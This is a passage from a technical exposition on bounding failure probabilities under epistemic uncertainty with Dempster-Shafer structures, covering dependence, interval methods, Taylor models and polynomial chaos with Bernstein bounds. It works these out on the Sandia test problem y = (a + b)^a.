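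The lower bound on the probability of an event is the smallest total mass that these conditions allow for the boxes whose outputs all lie inside the event. The upper bound is the largest total mass they allow for the boxes with at least one output in the event. Because the conditions are linear, finding each bound is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Daniel Berleant and Chaim Goodman-Strauss introduced this approach in 1998.

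In the small example, the conditions leave only one number free. If the both-high box has mass t, each mixed box must have 0.5 − t and the both-low box must have t. Since t can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the probability that the sum is at least 8 has bounds of 0 and 0.5. The table also includes a lower limit of 5:

| Dependence between X and Y | t | Probability that X + Y is at least 5 | Probability that X + Y is at least 8 |
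|---|---|---|---|
| Both high or both low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One high when the other is low | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the system fails at 8, the worst case is that X and Y are high together. If it fails at 5, the worst case is that one is always high when the other is low, which makes failure certain. The analyst therefore has to solve a separate linear program for each limit.

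Bounding the mass of each box separately is not enough. Ferson and colleagues divide a number X by a positive number Y. X has four intervals with a mass of 0.25 each, two of which include 0, and Y has three intervals with a mass of 1/3 each. Six of the 12 boxes allow the quotient to be 0, and any one of them could have a mass of 0.25. Adding up these maximum masses gives 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. The largest possible probability that the quotient is 0 is 0.5, the total mass of the two intervals for X that include 0.

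Fetz and Oberguggenberger (2004) solve the test problem in *Propagation of uncertainty through multivariate functions* and report that the results depend essentially on how the analyst forms the joint distribution. Trying different assumptions takes no extra model runs, because the model's output range over a box doesn't depend on the box's mass. Ten parameters with three intervals each give a linear program with 59,049 unknown masses but only 30 equations.

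Sometimes the dependence makes no difference. If X is a single interval with a mass of 1, each interval of Y belongs to only one box, which must take all of that interval's mass. Ferson and colleagues conclude that an analyst usually needn't worry about how a parameter known only as an interval depends on the others. The product XY is an exception, because strong independence narrows its bounds even though X is an interval.

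### Copulas and other partial knowledge

An analyst who knows more about the dependence can describe it with a copula. This is a function C(u, v) that gives the probability that X is in the lowest share u of its distribution while Y is in the lowest share v of its own. Three copulas are especially useful:

- Independence: C(u, v) = uv.
- Perfect dependence, where X and Y rise and fall together: C(u, v) = min(u, v).
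- Opposite dependence, where one rises as the other falls: C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0).

For any u and v, every copula has a value between those for opposite and perfect dependence.

To use a copula with two structures, the analyst puts the intervals of each in order, so that neither the lower ends nor the upper ends ever fall from one interval to the next. Let Pᵢ be the total mass of the first i intervals of X, and Qⱼ the total mass of the first j intervals of Y, with P₀ = Q₀ = 0. Then

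mᵢⱼ = C(Pᵢ, Qⱼ) − C(Pᵢ₋₁, Qⱼ) − C(Pᵢ, Qⱼ₋₁) + C(Pᵢ₋₁, Qⱼ₋₁).

In the small example, the mass of the both-high box works out as C(0.5, 0.5). Ferson and colleagues illustrate the method with the Frank copula,

C(u, v) = logₛ(1 + (sᵘ − 1)(sᵛ − 1)/(s − 1)),

where s sets the strength of the dependence. A value of about 0.01 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.6, which means that high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y. The probability of a sum of at least 8 is then 0.37. The normal copula, which describes the dependence in a bivariate normal distribution, gives 0.36 for the same rank correlation.

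Nested intervals can't be put in order this way. In the test problem, the interval [0.6, 0.9] for a lies inside [0.5, 1]. The analyst first has to replace the structure for a with an ordered one that has the same p-box, which loses some detail:

{([0.1, 0.5], 0.1), ([0.5, 0.9], 0.4), ([0.6, 0.9], 0.1), ([0.6, 1], 0.4)}.

A correlation without a copula constrains the result much less than people tend to expect. Ferson and colleagues take two numbers that are each equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 25. If they are independent, the probability that their sum is below 14 is 12.5 per cent. If we know only that their correlation is zero, that probability could be anything from 0 to about 40 per cent. Simulation programs that take a correlation as input produce a single answer by choosing a copula, often without telling the user.

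Sometimes the analyst knows only that two quantities tend to be high or low together. If this holds throughout their ranges, C(u, v) is at least uv for every u and v. In the small example, this raises the lower bound on the probability of failure at 8 from 0 to 0.25 but leaves the upper bound at 0.5. In Ferson and colleagues' examples, such knowledge narrows the bounds least in the tails, where risk analysts most need narrow bounds. Even a correlation of 0.999 does not prove that two quantities have this kind of dependence throughout their ranges.

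If the parameters share a cause, the analyst can include that cause in the model. For ten beams from one batch of steel, the analyst could write each beam's strength as the batch's average plus that beam's deviation from it. The deviations may well be independent even though the strengths are not. Analysts often don't know enough about the physics to do this.

### When assuming independence is unsafe

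Product masses satisfy all the constraints of the linear program, so the bounds under independence always lie within the bounds for unknown dependence. An analyst who assumes independence without evidence can therefore understate the plausibility of failure but never overstate it.

The effect of assuming independence depends on how many parameters must take dangerous values for the system to fail. Suppose three parameters each have a mass of 0.1 on a dangerous interval. If the system fails only when all three are in their dangerous intervals, independence gives a failure probability of 0.001, but without that assumption it could be as high as 0.1. If one dangerous value is enough, independence gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and without it the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous for systems with backups, which fail only when several things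 go wrong together. A fire or flood can disable all the backups at once, and Ferson and colleagues note that such common causes often matter more in practice than random hardware failures.

Assuming perfect dependence instead is not always cautious enough. Suppose X and Y are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the system fails if their sum is at least 1.5. The probability of failure is 0.125 under independence and 0.25 under perfect dependence. But suppose Y equals 1.5 − X when X is at least 0.5, and equals X otherwise. Y is still uniformly distributed, but the probability of failure is now 0.5. An analyst who tried only independence and perfect dependence would miss this case, even though its correlation of 0.75 lies between theirs.

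Ferson and colleagues soundly advise analysts to start with no assumption about dependence and add assumptions only as evidence supports them. With many parameters, however, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. If ten parameters each have a mass of 0.1 on a dangerous interval and any one of them can cause failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 with no assumption about dependence, compared with 0.65 under independence.

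Both sets of bounds use the same model runs, so the analyst can calculate both. If they lead to the same decision, the dependence needs no further study. If they don't, the analyst can assume independence only for parameters with clearly separate sources and causes, join those with product masses, and use the linear program to combine the result with the remaining parameters.

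## Propagating the structure one box at a time

Once every box has a mass, the analyst finds the smallest and largest output that the model can produce in each box, and gives the box's mass to the interval between them. If several boxes lead to the same interval, their masses add up. In symbols, with f(A × B) for the range of outputs over a box,

m(Y) = the sum of m(A × B) over all boxes whose range f(A × B) is Y.

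The result is a Dempster-Shafer structure on y, and its belief and plausibility bound the probability that y passes the limit. Terejanu and colleagues take the formula from Yager's 1986 paper, and *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* describes the same procedure for p-boxes that the analyst has cut into lists of intervals and probabilities. Sandia's software package Dakota can do these calculations. According to its *continuous_interval_uncertain* manual page, the user lists intervals and masses for each parameter and gets back belief and plausibility.

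### Why the procedure works

Let U be the set of all pairs (a, b) for which y exceeds 1.7. All of a box's outputs exceed 1.7 exactly when the box lies inside U, and some of them do exactly when the box and U share at least one pair. The belief and plausibility of y > 1.7 are therefore those of the claim that (a, b) lies in U, which is how Helton and colleagues define them, and propagation adds no further assumptions.

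For a continuous model, the outputs over a box fill the whole interval between the smallest and the largest. A model whose output jumps, for instance at the pressure where a relief valve opens, may skip some values in between. These gaps can matter when checking whether y lies in a certain range, but not when checking whether y passes a limit, which depends only on the smallest and largest outputs.

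The argument assumes exact ranges, but in practice the analyst often has only approximate ones. An interval that is too wide can only lower the belief and raise the plausibility, so the bounds are still valid, just less informative. An interval that is too narrow can raise the belief or lower the plausibility, and the analyst may then call a system safe when the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. A method guarantees enclosure if it always returns an interval that contains the exact range.

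### Checking only the corners

One box of the test problem has a in [0.1, 0.5] and b in [0, 0.2]. Since y = (a + b)^a rises with b, its smallest value is at b = 0, where y = a^a. This falls from 0.794 at a = 0.1 to 0.692 at a = 1/e (about 0.368), then rises to 0.707 at a = 0.5. The largest value is 0.3^0.1 = 0.887, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The exact range is therefore [0.692, 0.887].

A common shortcut is to run the model only at the corners of the box:

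| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.837 |

This gives [0.707, 0.887], which misses the minimum because it lies between two corners.

Using only the corner where both parameters are low and the corner where both are high is riskier still. Ayyub (2002), in *From Dissecting Ignorance to Solving Algebraic Problems*, solved the test problem this way for the Sandia workshop. For a in [0.1, 1] and b in [0, 1] he obtained [0.794, 2.0], but the true minimum is again 0.692. His rule takes the lowest base raised to the lowest power as the minimum, which is right only if the base is at least 1. When the base is below 1, a higher power gives a smaller result. On the box above, the same rule gives [0.794, 0.837] and misses both ends of the range.

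### Testing for monotonicity

The corners are enough if y only rises or only falls with each parameter over the whole box. Two runs per box are then enough, one for each end of the range of y. A box with n parameters has 2ⁿ corners, so with ten parameters, two runs replace the 1,024 needed to evaluate every corner.

An analyst who has a formula for the model can often prove that this condition holds. In the test problem, y rises with a wherever

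ln(a + b) + a/(a + b)

is positive. Take the box with a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0, 0.2]. The logarithm is at least ln 0.5 = −0.693, and the fraction is at least 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, so the sum is at least 0.021 and y rises with a throughout the box. The same reasoning works for all 12 boxes in which a is at least 0.5. It fails for the six boxes with a in [0.1, 0.5], where y first falls and then rises along the edge with the lowest b. Checking corners misses the minimum in all six.

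### Interval arithmetic and the repeated variable

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a formula with an interval, and every operation with a version that returns an interval containing all possible results. For example, [0.1, 0.5] + [0, 0.2] = [0.1, 0.7]. Raising [0.1, 0.7] to a power in [0.1, 0.5] gives values from 0.1^0.5 = 0.316 to 0.7^0.1 = 0.965. The result, [0.316, 0.965], contains the exact range but is more than three times as wide.

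The extra width arises because a occurs twice in the formula. To reach 0.316, a would have to be 0.1 in the base and 0.5 in the exponent at the same time. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated numbers, a flaw known as the dependency problem. *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* gives the example of x − x, which is 0 for any x in [0, 1], although interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

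Rewriting the formula can help. For x in [0, 1], these three expressions describe the same function, whose exact range is [0, 0.25]:

| Expression | Result of interval arithmetic |
|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² | [0, 0.25] |

The last expression contains x only once, so interval arithmetic is exact. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) recommends the nested form in the second row, called the Horner form, because it often gives tighter results for polynomials. *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings* (2025), which relies on interval arithmetic, reports an automatic rewriting that cut the occurrences of variables in one expression from 23 to 14. No obvious rewriting removes the second a from (a + b)^a.

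A computer also has to round its results. In *A Verified MATLAB Toolbox for the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Auer, Luther and colleagues round every lower end down and every upper end up, so the computed interval still contains the exact one.

### Cutting the box into pieces

Interval arithmetic becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. The analyst can therefore cut a box into pieces, bound y on each piece, and take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. In the example only a needs cutting, because b occurs once in the formula. With all ends rounded outward, the methods so far give:

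| Method | Computed range | Guarantees enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners, both low and both high | [0.794, 0.837] | No |
| All four corners | [0.707, 0.887] | No |
| Interval arithmetic | [0.316, 0.965] | Yes |
| Interval arithmetic, a in 8 pieces | [0.656, 0.901] | Yes |
| Interval arithmetic, a in 100 pieces | [0.689, 0.888] | Yes |
| Exact range | [0.692, 0.887] | – |

Progress is slow, because halving the width of the pieces only about halves the error. With ten parameters it also takes a lot of computation, since cutting each parameter's interval into 8 pieces makes more than a billion small boxes.

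The mean-value form needs fewer pieces. It starts from the value of f at a point x₀ inside a piece X and adds the most that f can change on the way to any other point:

f(x) lies in f(x₀) + f′(X) × (X − x₀),

where f′(X) is an interval containing every slope of f over the piece. The slope may be poorly known, but the formula multiplies it by X − x₀, which shrinks with the piece, so halving the pieces cuts the error to about a quarter. With b = 0 and a in 8 pieces, this form gives a lower bound of 0.690 on y, where plain interval arithmetic gives 0.656. On large pieces the mean-value form can be the worse of the two, so *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings* computes both and keeps their overlap.

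Global optimisation with intervals saves work by cutting only the pieces that could still contain the extreme value. One run at a = 0.375 and b = 0 gives y = 0.6923, so the minimum is no higher than that. The mean-value form proves that y stays above 0.694 in the five pieces where a is below 0.3 or above 0.45. The analyst can discard these and cut the remaining three further. The search ends when the gap between the best value found and the lowest remaining bound is small enough. If the analyst stops early, the lowest remaining bound is still a valid lower bound on the minimum.

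### Taylor models

A Taylor model, an idea developed by Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, describes f over a box by a polynomial p and a remainder interval I, such that

f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the box.

The polynomial represents how the result depends on each variable, so two occurrences of a variable can cancel. For example, in x − x the polynomials subtract to exactly 0. Interval arithmetic applies only to the remainder, which is usually small.

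The computer builds the Taylor model for a long formula step by step. To add two models, it adds their polynomials and their remainders. Multiplying two polynomials produces terms of higher order than the model keeps, and *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) explains that the computer has to add a bound on these terms to the remainder. Rounding errors go there too, as *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes for its own software. The remainder therefore covers everything the polynomial leaves out, so the method guarantees enclosure if the computer also bounds the polynomial's range safely.

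According to *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025), the error of a Taylor model of order n shrinks like the size of the box to the power n + 1. Halving the size of the pieces therefore cuts the error of a second-order model to about an eighth. For the test box with b = 0 and the interval for a cut into 8 pieces, such a model gives a lower bound within 0.0001 of the exact minimum. The bound would be much looser on the uncut box, because a^a bends sharply near a = 0.1 and the remainder is large there.

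### Ordinary optimisers

All the guaranteed methods require access to the model's formula or program. Interval arithmetic and Taylor models replace each operation in it, which is impossible if the analyst can only submit inputs and read outputs. To find the output range of such a black box, the analyst runs a minimisation and a maximisation, as *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) explains.

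An ordinary optimiser tries points in the box and keeps the best. Each bound it finds is a value the model produces, so the interval can be too narrow but never too wide. A denser search makes this error less likely, but can rule it out only if the analyst knows something more about the model, such as a limit on its slope.

pyuncertainnumber's *Propagation of epistemic uncertainty*, a tutorial for a Python package, compares several methods on the function x³ + y + z, with x in [1, 5], y in [7, 13] and z in [5, 10]. The function rises with every parameter, so its exact range is [13, 148]. Checking corners and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier runs to choose the next point, both find it. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best points found so far, returns [13.02, 147.76], slightly too narrow. The Cauchy deviate method returns [−11.7, 100.7]. It estimates the width of the output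 from random samples on the assumption that the model is nearly linear, and the cube breaks that assumption badly. An analyst who used this result to test a limit of 120 would find no possibility of exceeding it.

Auer and colleagues give a harder example, sin(x²) for x between about 0 and 100. Near x = 100 the function completes a full wave each time x grows by 0.03, so checking corners gives wrong results. They also compare interval arithmetic with a gradient-descent optimiser, which moves downhill from a starting point. In the largest test, interval arithmetic took 8 seconds and the optimiser about 48, and the optimiser's results lay inside the bounds guaranteed by interval arithmetic. The optimiser probably missed some peaks and troughs. Auer and colleagues suggest instead that interval arithmetic may be too cautious on wide intervals, but x occurs only once in sin(x²), so interval arithmetic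 should be exact apart from rounding.

Another way to bound the range is to replace the model with a polynomial, whose coefficients then limit its values.

### The 18 boxes of the test problem

The exact ranges of y, to three decimals, are:

| b | a in [0.1, 0.5] | a in [0.5, 1] | a in [0.6, 0.9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [0.692, 0.887] | [0.707, 1.200] | [0.736, 1.090] |
| [0.2, 0.4] | [0.811, 0.949] | [0.837, 1.400] | [0.875, 1.266] |
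| [0.3, 0.5] | [0.858, 1.000] | [0.894, 1.500] | [0.939, 1.354] |
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.898, 1.049] | [0.949, 1.600] | [1.000, 1.440] |
| [0.6, 0.8] | [0.956, 1.140] | [1.049, 1.800] | [1.116, 1.612] |
| [0.6, 1] | [0.956, 1.225] | [1.049, 2.000] | [1.116, 1.782] |

No range lies wholly above 1.7, so the belief that y exceeds 1.7 is 0. Three ranges extend above it. With averaged sources and product masses, their masses are:

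| a | b | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.120 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.6, 1] | 0.4 × 0.067 = 0.027 |
| [0.6, 0.9] | [0.6, 1] | 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033 |

They add up to 0.18, so

0 ≤ Prob(y > 1.7) ≤ 0.18.

Terejanu and colleagues report the same bounds and note that they agree with an earlier solution by Oberkampf and Helton.

Strong independence would not narrow these bounds, because y rises with both parameters in the three boxes that matter. If the limit is lowered, the belief is above 0. For y > 1.1, the belief is 0.18 and the plausibility is 0.88.

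Terejanu and colleagues found the ranges with a genetic algorithm, interval arithmetic and their own polynomial method, and got the same bounds for 1.7 each time. Checking the corners of each box also gives these bounds. In the three boxes that matter, a + b is at least 1.1, so a higher a raises y through both the base and the exponent. Interval arithmetic therefore gives exact ranges even though a appears twice, and the extremes of y lie at the corners.

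The choice of method matters a great deal at the low end of y's range. Suppose the system fails if y drops below 0.695. With the exact ranges, the plausibility of failure is 0.011, the mass of the one box whose range starts at 0.692. Checking only the corners of each box gives 0, which wrongly rules out failure. Plain interval arithmetic gives 0.14, which is valid but about thirteen times too high.

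### The same problem under other choices

The bounds of 0 and 0.18 depend on the assumptions that a and b are independent and that averaging is the right way to pool the sources.

If the analyst assumes nothing about the dependence between a and b, the linear program raises the upper bound to 0.367. In the worst case, b is in one of its two highest intervals only when a is in [0.5, 1]. Those two intervals have a total mass of 0.3 + 0.067 = 0.367, all of which can be paired with [0.5, 1] because that interval has a mass of 0.4.

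Recent work handles partly known dependence by giving each box a lower and an upper limit on its mass. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) carries such limits through a neural network layer by layer, together with bounds on the copula. The resulting probability bounds hold for every distribution that fits the inputs. Limiting each box separately can loosen these bounds, though. In the test problem, it would raise the upper bound from 0.367 to 0.433 (0.3 + 0.067 + 0.067).

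Changing how the sources are pooled has a larger effect. Dempster's rule leaves a in [0.6, 0.9] and b no higher than 0.5, so y can't exceed 1.4^0.9 = 1.354, and the probability of passing 1.7 is 0. Yager's rule gives nearly all the mass for b to the whole range [0, 1], and the upper bound becomes 0.947. The belief is 0 in every case, but the upper bound varies widely:

| Pooling | Dependence | Upper bound on Prob(y > 1.7) |
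|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Independent | 0 |
| Averaging | Independent | 0.18 |
| Averaging | Unknown | 0.367 |
| Envelope | Independent | 0.76 |
| Yager's rule | Independent | 0.947 |

Pooling is therefore the step that matters most here. Running the model separately for each pairing of sources shows where the disagreement lies. Assuming independence, the upper bounds are:

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
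|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0 |

The average of these six numbers is 0.18, because pooling with equal weights and then multiplying masses amounts to averaging the six analyses. An engineer who saw only the 0.18 would not learn that half the pairings rule out failure, while one allows a failure probability of 0.72.

*Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* (Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, 2004) reports that participants largely agreed on the answers to the test problems despite their different methods, and lists pooling, dependence and black-box models among the topics that needed more research. For this problem, a better search for the ranges would not affect the results, but one more fact about a could change them a lot. If further study showed that a is never above 0.9, as source A₁ holds, the interval [0.5, 1] would shrink to [0.5, 0.9], and the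 upper bound under averaging and independence would fall from 0.18 to 0.06.

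## Bounding the output with polynomial chaos and Bernstein polynomials

Terejanu and colleagues presented such a method at the 2010 American Control Conference. They run the model at selected points in each box, fit a polynomial to the results and bound the polynomial, so the method does not require access to the model's equations.

The fit comes from polynomial chaos, which goes back to a 1938 paper by Norbert Wiener and is unrelated to chaos theory. Engineers normally use it to propagate probability distributions through models, including differential equations. Monti, Ponci and Valtorta (2010), in *Extending Polynomial Chaos to Include Interval Analysis*, adapted it to uncertainties without a probability density. Terejanu and colleagues write that this approach still needed sampling or an optimiser in most cases to find the polynomial's range. They replace that search with the Bernstein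 form, whose coefficients give the bounds directly.

### Fitting the polynomial

The analyst first rescales each interval to run from −1 to 1. For a in [0.1, 0.5], this means writing a = 0.3 + 0.2u. The output then becomes a sum of Legendre polynomials,

y ≈ c₀P₀(u) + c₁P₁(u) + c₂P₂(u) + …,

where P₀ = 1, P₁ = u and P₂ = (3u² − 1)/2. With two parameters, the terms are products such as P₂(u)P₁(v), and the analyst keeps every term up to a chosen total degree, called the order.

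The product of two different Legendre polynomials averages to zero over the interval, so each coefficient has its own formula:

cₖ = (average of y × Pₖ) / (average of Pₖ²).

Gauss-Legendre quadrature estimates the upper average from model runs at a few well-chosen points.

Take y = a^a for a in [0.1, 0.5], which is the test problem at b = 0. Quadrature with five runs gives c₀ = 0.7138, c₁ = −0.0370 and c₂ = 0.0351, and the second-order polynomial is

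y ≈ 0.6963 − 0.0370u + 0.0526u².

### Why the uniform distribution does no harm here

The averages weight every part of the interval equally, as if u were uniformly distributed. Assuming a uniform distribution caused trouble in Monte Carlo simulation, but here it only determines how the polynomial fits the model, because the method keeps the polynomial's range and discards everything the expansion implies about probabilities. If the polynomial matched the model exactly, any other distribution covering the whole interval would give the same range.

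With a finite number of terms, the weighting affects where the errors occur. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) points out that a fit with constant weight is optimal in mean square only if the true distribution is uniform. That matters little here because the bounds depend on the largest error, not an average. Terejanu and colleagues say that any other distribution on a bounded interval would also work, but they do not settle how much the choice affects the results.

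### The Bernstein form

To bound the polynomial, the analyst rescales again, to a variable t that runs from 0 to 1, and rewrites the polynomial in terms of the Bernstein polynomials of degree d:

Bᵢ(t) = (d choose i) × tⁱ(1 − t)^(d−i), for i = 0, 1, …, d.

These are never negative between 0 and 1, and they add up to one at every t. The polynomial is therefore a weighted average of its Bernstein coefficients, and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If qⱼ is the coefficient of tʲ, the Bernstein coefficients are

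βᵢ = the sum of qⱼ × (i choose j) / (d choose j) over all j from 0 to i.

In the example, u = 2t − 1 turns the polynomial into 0.7858 − 0.2845t + 0.2106t². Its Bernstein coefficients are

β₀ = 0.7858,

β₁ = 0.7858 − 0.2845/2 = 0.6436,

β₂ = 0.7858 − 0.2845 + 0.2106 = 0.7119,

so the polynomial lies in [0.644, 0.786]. The first and last coefficients are always the polynomial's values at the two ends, so the upper bound of 0.786 is exact. The lower bound is too cautious, since the polynomial's minimum is 0.690. Cutting the interval in half and calculating new coefficients for each half raises the lower bound to 0.678, which reduces the gap from 0.046 to 0.012. This takes no further model runs.

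Terejanu and colleagues illustrate the two-parameter case with y = 5 + u + v + uv, where u and v each run from −1 to 1. Substituting u = 2s − 1 and v = 2t − 1 gives y = 4 + 4st. Its Bernstein coefficients are 4, 4, 4 and 8, so y lies in [4, 8]. Both bounds are exact because each coefficient is the value of y at a corner of the parameter domain. Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives the wider interval [2, 8].

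If the model is a polynomial, these bounds hold without any fitting error. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy use them this way to bound failure probabilities in *Uncertainty Quantification for Polynomial Systems via Bernstein Expansions*. Two mathematics papers from 2026 also use Bernstein coefficients, in exact arithmetic, to prove inequalities. *A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* is about the symmetric convex shape that packs the plane least densely, and *A Proof of Albertson's Conjecture* is about how often the edges of a graph must cross.

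### A guarantee for the polynomial, not for the model

For most models the polynomial is only an approximation. The exact range of a^a over [0.1, 0.5] is [0.692, 0.794], but the second-order polynomial never exceeds 0.786 because it doesn't rise steeply enough near a = 0.1. The upper bound is therefore too low for the model, although it is correct for the polynomial. Adding a third-order term reduces the error at a = 0.1 from 0.0085 to about 0.002, and a fourth-order term brings it below 0.001.

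Leaving out higher-order terms causes truncation error. Cutting the polynomial's range into more pieces doesn't reduce this error, because it only gives a more accurate range for the same inaccurate polynomial.

### The experiment on the test problem

Terejanu and colleagues tried the method on all 18 boxes of y = (a + b)^a. They used a fifth-order expansion for each box, with 20 quadrature points in each direction, which took 400 model runs per box and 7,200 in total. They calculated the Bernstein coefficients with 11 subdivisions in each direction. The upper bound on the probability that y exceeds 1.7 was 0.18, which agrees with the bounds from interval arithmetic and a genetic algorithm.

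This agreement is a weak test of accuracy. The upper ends of the exact ranges closest to 1.7 are 1.612 and 1.782, and no lower end is above 1.116. Every end could be wrong by 0.08 without changing the answer. The intervals themselves show clear errors:

| a | b | Interval from the 2010 experiment | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.5] | [0, 0.2] | [0.687, 0.909] | [0.692, 0.887] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.2] | [0.721, 1.222] | [0.707, 1.200] |
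| [0.5, 1] | [0.6, 0.8] | [1.069, 1.834] | [1.049, 1.800] |
| [0.6, 0.9] | [0.6, 0.8] | [1.123, 1.623] | [1.116, 1.612] |

All 18 upper ends are too high, which is safe. But 12 of the lower ends are also too high, so those intervals leave out values the model can produce.

The consequences depend on the limit. For y > 1.06, the published intervals give a belief of 0.33, but the exact ranges give only 0.18. If the system instead fails when y drops below 0.71, the published intervals understate the plausibility of failure by a factor of five, giving 0.011 where the exact ranges give 0.056.

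The finite expansion can't be the main cause of the high lower ends, which Terejanu and colleagues attribute to it and call a reason for concern. For a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0.6, 0.8], the model is so smooth that a correct second-order fit stays within 0.01 of it, and a correct fifth-order fit errs by far less than 0.001, but the published lower end is 0.02 too high. The Bernstein step didn't cause the error either, because it can only push the lower end down.

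The errors also follow a pattern. Both ends are about 2 per cent too high in all six boxes with a in [0.5, 1], and about 0.7 per cent too high in all six with a in [0.6, 0.9]. Such constant factors suggest a mistake in the calculation. Terejanu and colleagues also report 19 terms in the expansion, but their formula gives 21. A correct calculation would probably have been much more accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method can work.

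### Checking the truncation error

The simplest check is to run the model at a few points that the fit did not use, including the corners and the places where the polynomial is smallest and largest. One run at a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 gives 1.049, which disproves the published lower bound of 1.069. A steady decline in the size of the coefficients also suggests that the missing terms are small. For a^a, the second- to fourth-order coefficients are 0.035, −0.006 and 0.0016.

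He and Hussaini (2023) prove in *Mixed aleatory and epistemic uncertainty propagation using Dempster–Shafer theory* that if the polynomial is within ε of the model everywhere, the ends of each output interval are off by at most ε. The analyst can therefore make the bounds valid again by lowering every lower end and raising every upper end by ε. Without this step, even a tiny error can put an interval's whole mass on the wrong side of a limit close to one of the interval's ends.

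The hard part is making the polynomial accurate everywhere, because a small average error doesn't guarantee a small error at every point. The second-order fit to a^a has a root-mean-square error of only 0.0024, but at a = 0.1 it is off by 0.0085. Chen (2014), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Models*, notes that an earlier method by Jakeman, Eldred and Xiu requires error control at every point, which can be difficult in practice. Chen relaxes the requirement to an average error for some purposes, but still assumes control at every point to show that a Dempster-Shafer structure converges.

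Extra model runs can only suggest a value for ε, because the worst error may lie between them. A proof needs a bound on the model's derivatives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order*, split a function into a polynomial and a remainder, as Taylor models do. One of their formulas covers the polynomial that passes through nine points of a square: the corners, the midpoints of the sides and the centre. If a single variable runs over an interval of half-width r, the formula reduces to

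error ≤ (√3/27) × r³ × (largest size of the third derivative).

After rescaling, the formula also applies to the box with a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0.6, 0.8]. It gives an error bound of 0.007, nearly all of it due to the third derivative in a, which reaches about 6.6. Nine model runs and this bound guarantee that y stays within [1.042, 1.807]. However, bounding the derivatives requires a formula for the model, so the method no longer works on a black box.

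### Kinks, jumps and spikes

Polynomials are smooth, so they approximate smooth models best. In a tutorial on polynomial chaos, Eck notes that the expansion converges faster for smoother functions, and suggests reformulating problems that have discontinuities.

Even a kink in the function can make the expansion's bounds inaccurate. For u in [−1, 1], the function |u| has a range of [0, 1], but its second-order expansion, 3/16 + (15/16)u², has a range of about [0.19, 1.13]. The fourth-order expansion still has a minimum of 0.12. If failure means a value below 0.1, both expansions wrongly rule out failure.

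At a jump, the polynomial overshoots by about 9 per cent of the height of the jump, however high its order. A narrow spike can be worse, because the fit may miss it altogether. With 20 quadrature points, the largest gaps between points span nearly 8 per cent of the interval, and a spike that fits inside a gap does not affect the coefficients.

If the analyst knows where the kink or jump is, they can cut the box there and fit a separate polynomial on each side, but with a black-box model they often don't know where it is.

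### Many parameters and sparse expansions

With n parameters and order p, the expansion has

(n + p)! / (n! p!)

terms. At order 5 this is 21 terms for two parameters and 3,003 for ten. Quadrature becomes too expensive much sooner. It takes six points in each direction to recover a fifth-degree polynomial exactly, which means 36 runs for two parameters and about 60 million for ten. Fitting the coefficients by least squares to a sample of runs is much cheaper, but still needs at least as many runs as there are terms.

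Sparse expansions keep only the terms that matter most. One way to choose them in advance is to keep a term with degrees α₁, …, αₙ only if

(α₁^q + … + αₙ^q)^(1/q) ≤ p.

Lowering q from 1 to 0.75 reduces the number of terms from 3,003 to 396, mainly by dropping terms in which several parameters interact. Least angle regression then uses the model runs to select among the remaining terms, starting with the one most closely correlated with the output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (2025) describes least angle regression and the related LASSO method as common ways to reduce the number of terms.

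Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, use sparse expansions twice. They first fit one polynomial to the model over the full range of every parameter. They then choose a probability level for each parameter, which picks out an interval from each p-box, and these intervals together form a box. The first polynomial lets them find the smallest and largest outputs over each box without new model runs. These two outputs are functions of the probability levels alone, and Schöbi and Sudret fit two more polynomials to them.

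They tested this on the Rosenbrock function,

y = 100(x₂ − x₁²)² + (1 − x₁)².

The function is a polynomial, so the first fit was exact. The second fit was much harder. When seven experts each gave an interval for each parameter, the smallest and largest outputs each took at most 49 values, one for each box, with jumps in between. Schöbi and Sudret needed about 1,000 samples to reduce the mean squared error to 5 per cent of the variance. For so few boxes, they suggest skipping the second fit and propagating the 49 boxes directly.

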